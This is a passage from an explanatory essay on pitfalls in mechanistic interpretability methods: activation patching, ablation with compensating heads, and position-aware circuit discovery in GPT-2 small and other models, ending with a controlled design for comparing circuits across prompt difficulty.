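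Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP block to carry information about which name comes first in an IOI prompt. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the logit difference, although patching all the block's hidden values slightly increased it. They then took out the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, like h₁ in the example. Patching along the rest removed only 13.5%. For a direction trained in the residual stream, the same step lowered the figure only from 140.7% to 127.5%. MLP blocks are especially vulnerable to this effect because at least three-quarters of the dimensions of GPT-2 small's hidden MLP values don't affect the block's output.

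Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general explanation of why some learned patches outperform a patch of the whole vector. If a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole vector. In the tiny network, patching along (1, 1, 0) changes the output by +4, along (1, −1, 0) by −4, and along h₃ by +4. The total is 4, the difference between 7 and 3. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

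Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction changed the model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess in their experiments by training the patch to match the effect of the whole replacement, instead of training it to have the largest possible effect. If a learned patch has a larger effect on hard prompts than on easy ones, patching the whole vector in both can show whether the difference comes from the model or from how the patch was trained.

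Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that simpler patches also produce unusual values. They repeated Feng and Steinhardt's method, which uses average differences to swap binding IDs, and found that the patched values differed noticeably from natural ones. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the binding results. The difference is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate parts of the model that are normally inactive.

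In one of their constructed examples, a network adds the outputs of three units and chooses class A if the total is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input produces a total of 0.5, so the patch seems to work. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input of either class.

Another example is more worrying for comparisons between variants. The same patch produces class A when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75, but class C when it is above. Without the patch, the network wouldn't choose class C until the number reached 1. If hard prompts happened to supply larger numbers, the patch would work on easy prompts and fail on hard ones even if the model handled both the same way.

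Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising patched values far from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched values closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In small artificial networks, directions trained with a version of the penalty worked better on new classes. But keeping patched values close to natural ones doesn't guarantee that a patch won't affect silent parts of the model.

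### When other heads compensate

Disabling a component can also mislead, because other components may make up for its loss, as the backup heads in IOI do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that disabling the three Name Movers together with the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small did 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

Suppose three attention heads write the answer on both easy and hard prompts, but backup heads can replace them only on easy ones. Disabling the three heads would then lower accuracy only on hard prompts. They would look specific to hard prompts, although the intact model uses them for both.

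*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that compensation is common on ordinary text across model families and sizes, though it rarely makes up for the whole loss. It also has more than one cause. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the effect in IOI to two heads that lower the scores of names they attend to. When the Name Movers are disabled, these heads attend less to the right name and so lower its score less. The backup heads instead compensate by attending more to the right name and copying it.

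Circuit searches on the intact model are bad at finding backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can get the same scores as an irrelevant component. Their method disables the main heads, which researchers must already know, and measures how much more important each remaining head becomes. It ranked a backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 58.1% for EAP-IG and 50% for guessing. Most of the comparisons between variants used EAP-IG, so the circuits they found could easily have left out backups.

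Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that compensating components switch on at all. They argue that many components constantly push against a signal in proportion to its strength, like a counterweight. Removing the signal removes the push, which looks like compensation. They describe a component's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γ × λ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal from the opposite prompt. "Own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

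They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Of 81 directions in the models' internal values, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. A component that switches on should show a jump instead, but a gradual curve could look similar to a straight line over this range. In IOI, three of the ten heads they could test did not fit the pattern, so some heads may still work as true backups.

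On this account, setting a component to zero can amount to a different intervention on easy and hard prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has a value of 10 for true statements at both difficulties, but its value for false statements is 2 on easy prompts and 6 on hard ones. The neutral values are halfway between, at 6 and 8. For a true statement, setting the neuron to zero then corresponds to λ = −1.5 on easy prompts and −4 on hard ones. Both go past the signal for a false statement, the second much further. Setting the neuron to the halfway value for each difficulty would remove the signal equally in both cases.

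### Prompts of different lengths

Patching usually copies a value to the same position in another prompt, which makes sense only if the two positions have the same role. If every digit is a token, the third token of "12+25=" is the plus sign, while the third token of "48210937+35526418=" is a digit. The four digits in the first prompt also can't be matched one-to-one with the sixteen in the second. Numbers can be aligned by their leading digits or by their units digits, but either choice assumes something about which digits the model treats alike.

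Most automatic searches get around this by adding up an edge's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with that, which I illustrate with invented scores. First, an edge that scores +10 at one position and −9 at another gets a total of 1 and looks unimportant. Second, an edge that scores 1 at each of 20 positions gets a total of 20, which ranks it above an edge that scores 15 at the one position where it matters. On a prompt twice as long, the weak edge might reach 40. A search could therefore return different circuits for short and long prompts just because long prompts have more positions to add up.

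Both problems were substantial when Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small. Letting positive and negative scores cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Summing scores over positions instead of taking the highest one changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when only the sample changed.

Their method scores each edge separately at each position, and also scores the connections through which an attention head brings information from one position to another. To handle prompts of different lengths, researchers divide the text into labelled spans. In prompts about how long something lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled "subject", even though "Black Plague" has more words. The method adds up the scores within each span, averages them over the prompts and builds a circuit from the spans.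 In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, these circuits matched the models' answers with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position.

The spans have to appear in the same order in every prompt, so this works better for longer names than for extra people. The third person in a list of three has no matching span in a list of two. Putting all the people into one span would solve that, but would again combine scores from positions that may have different functions. Spans defined by a language model had a similar weakness when they grouped all four digits of a year together. At small sizes, the resulting circuits were less faithful than circuits based on spans that separated the first two digits from the last two.

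### A controlled comparison

The following design compares a list of four people with a list of twelve. If every name and food is one token, "Pete loves pie." has four tokens. The easy prompt contains four such statements and eight filler sentences of the same length, such as "It was cold." The hard prompt contains twelve statements. Both end with "Pete loves", and the answer is "pie".

1. **Match the length and layout.** Put Pete third in both lists, and put the filler after the fourth person. The prompts then line up token for token, so neither text length nor Pete's position can explain a difference. Because filler is itself unusual, repeat the easy version with other filler and check how much the circuit changes.
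2. **Match the words.** Draw the names and foods in both variants from the same set. This rules out rare words.
3. **Keep only correct answers.** Also choose easy and hard prompts with similar logit differences. This rules out failed attempts and small denominators. The results then apply only to the prompts that remain.
4. **Corrupt both variants alike.** Change the final "Pete" to "Joe", who is also among the first four people on the list. Each corrupted prompt is then an ordinary prompt from the same variant, which rules out the effects of noise and of unequal corruption. Exchanging "pie" and "jam" in the list provides a second corruption that may reveal other components.
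5. **Repeat the search.** Find ten circuits for each variant, using new prompts each time. If circuits from different variants overlap as much as circuits from the same variant, chance is enough to explain their differences.
6. **Test transfer both ways.** Run every circuit on both variants at several sizes. If the circuits are interchangeable, they probably contain alternative routes for the same computation. If they fail in both directions, the explanation can't be that one circuit is simply better. Check that the patched values are about equally far from natural ones in both variants, because otherwise the patches themselves could cause the failure.
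7. **Look for backups.** Disable any heads that seem specific to the hard variant, first alone and then with the backups found for each variant. This rules out heads that seem unimportant on easy prompts only because others replace them.
8. **Include two mechanisms that are known to differ.** The small models trained on two rules can show whether the tests detect a clear difference. A closer match is to ask "Who loves pie?" about the same lists, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such questions need an early lookup that questions about Pete's food can do without. If the tests miss that difference, finding none between four and twelve people means little.

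Even when the words are matched, lists of twelve people are probably rarer in training text than lists of four. Researchers could train a small model from scratch on equal numbers of both. If it still used different circuits for the two lengths, rarity couldn't be the reason, although a larger model trained on ordinary text might handle the lists differently.
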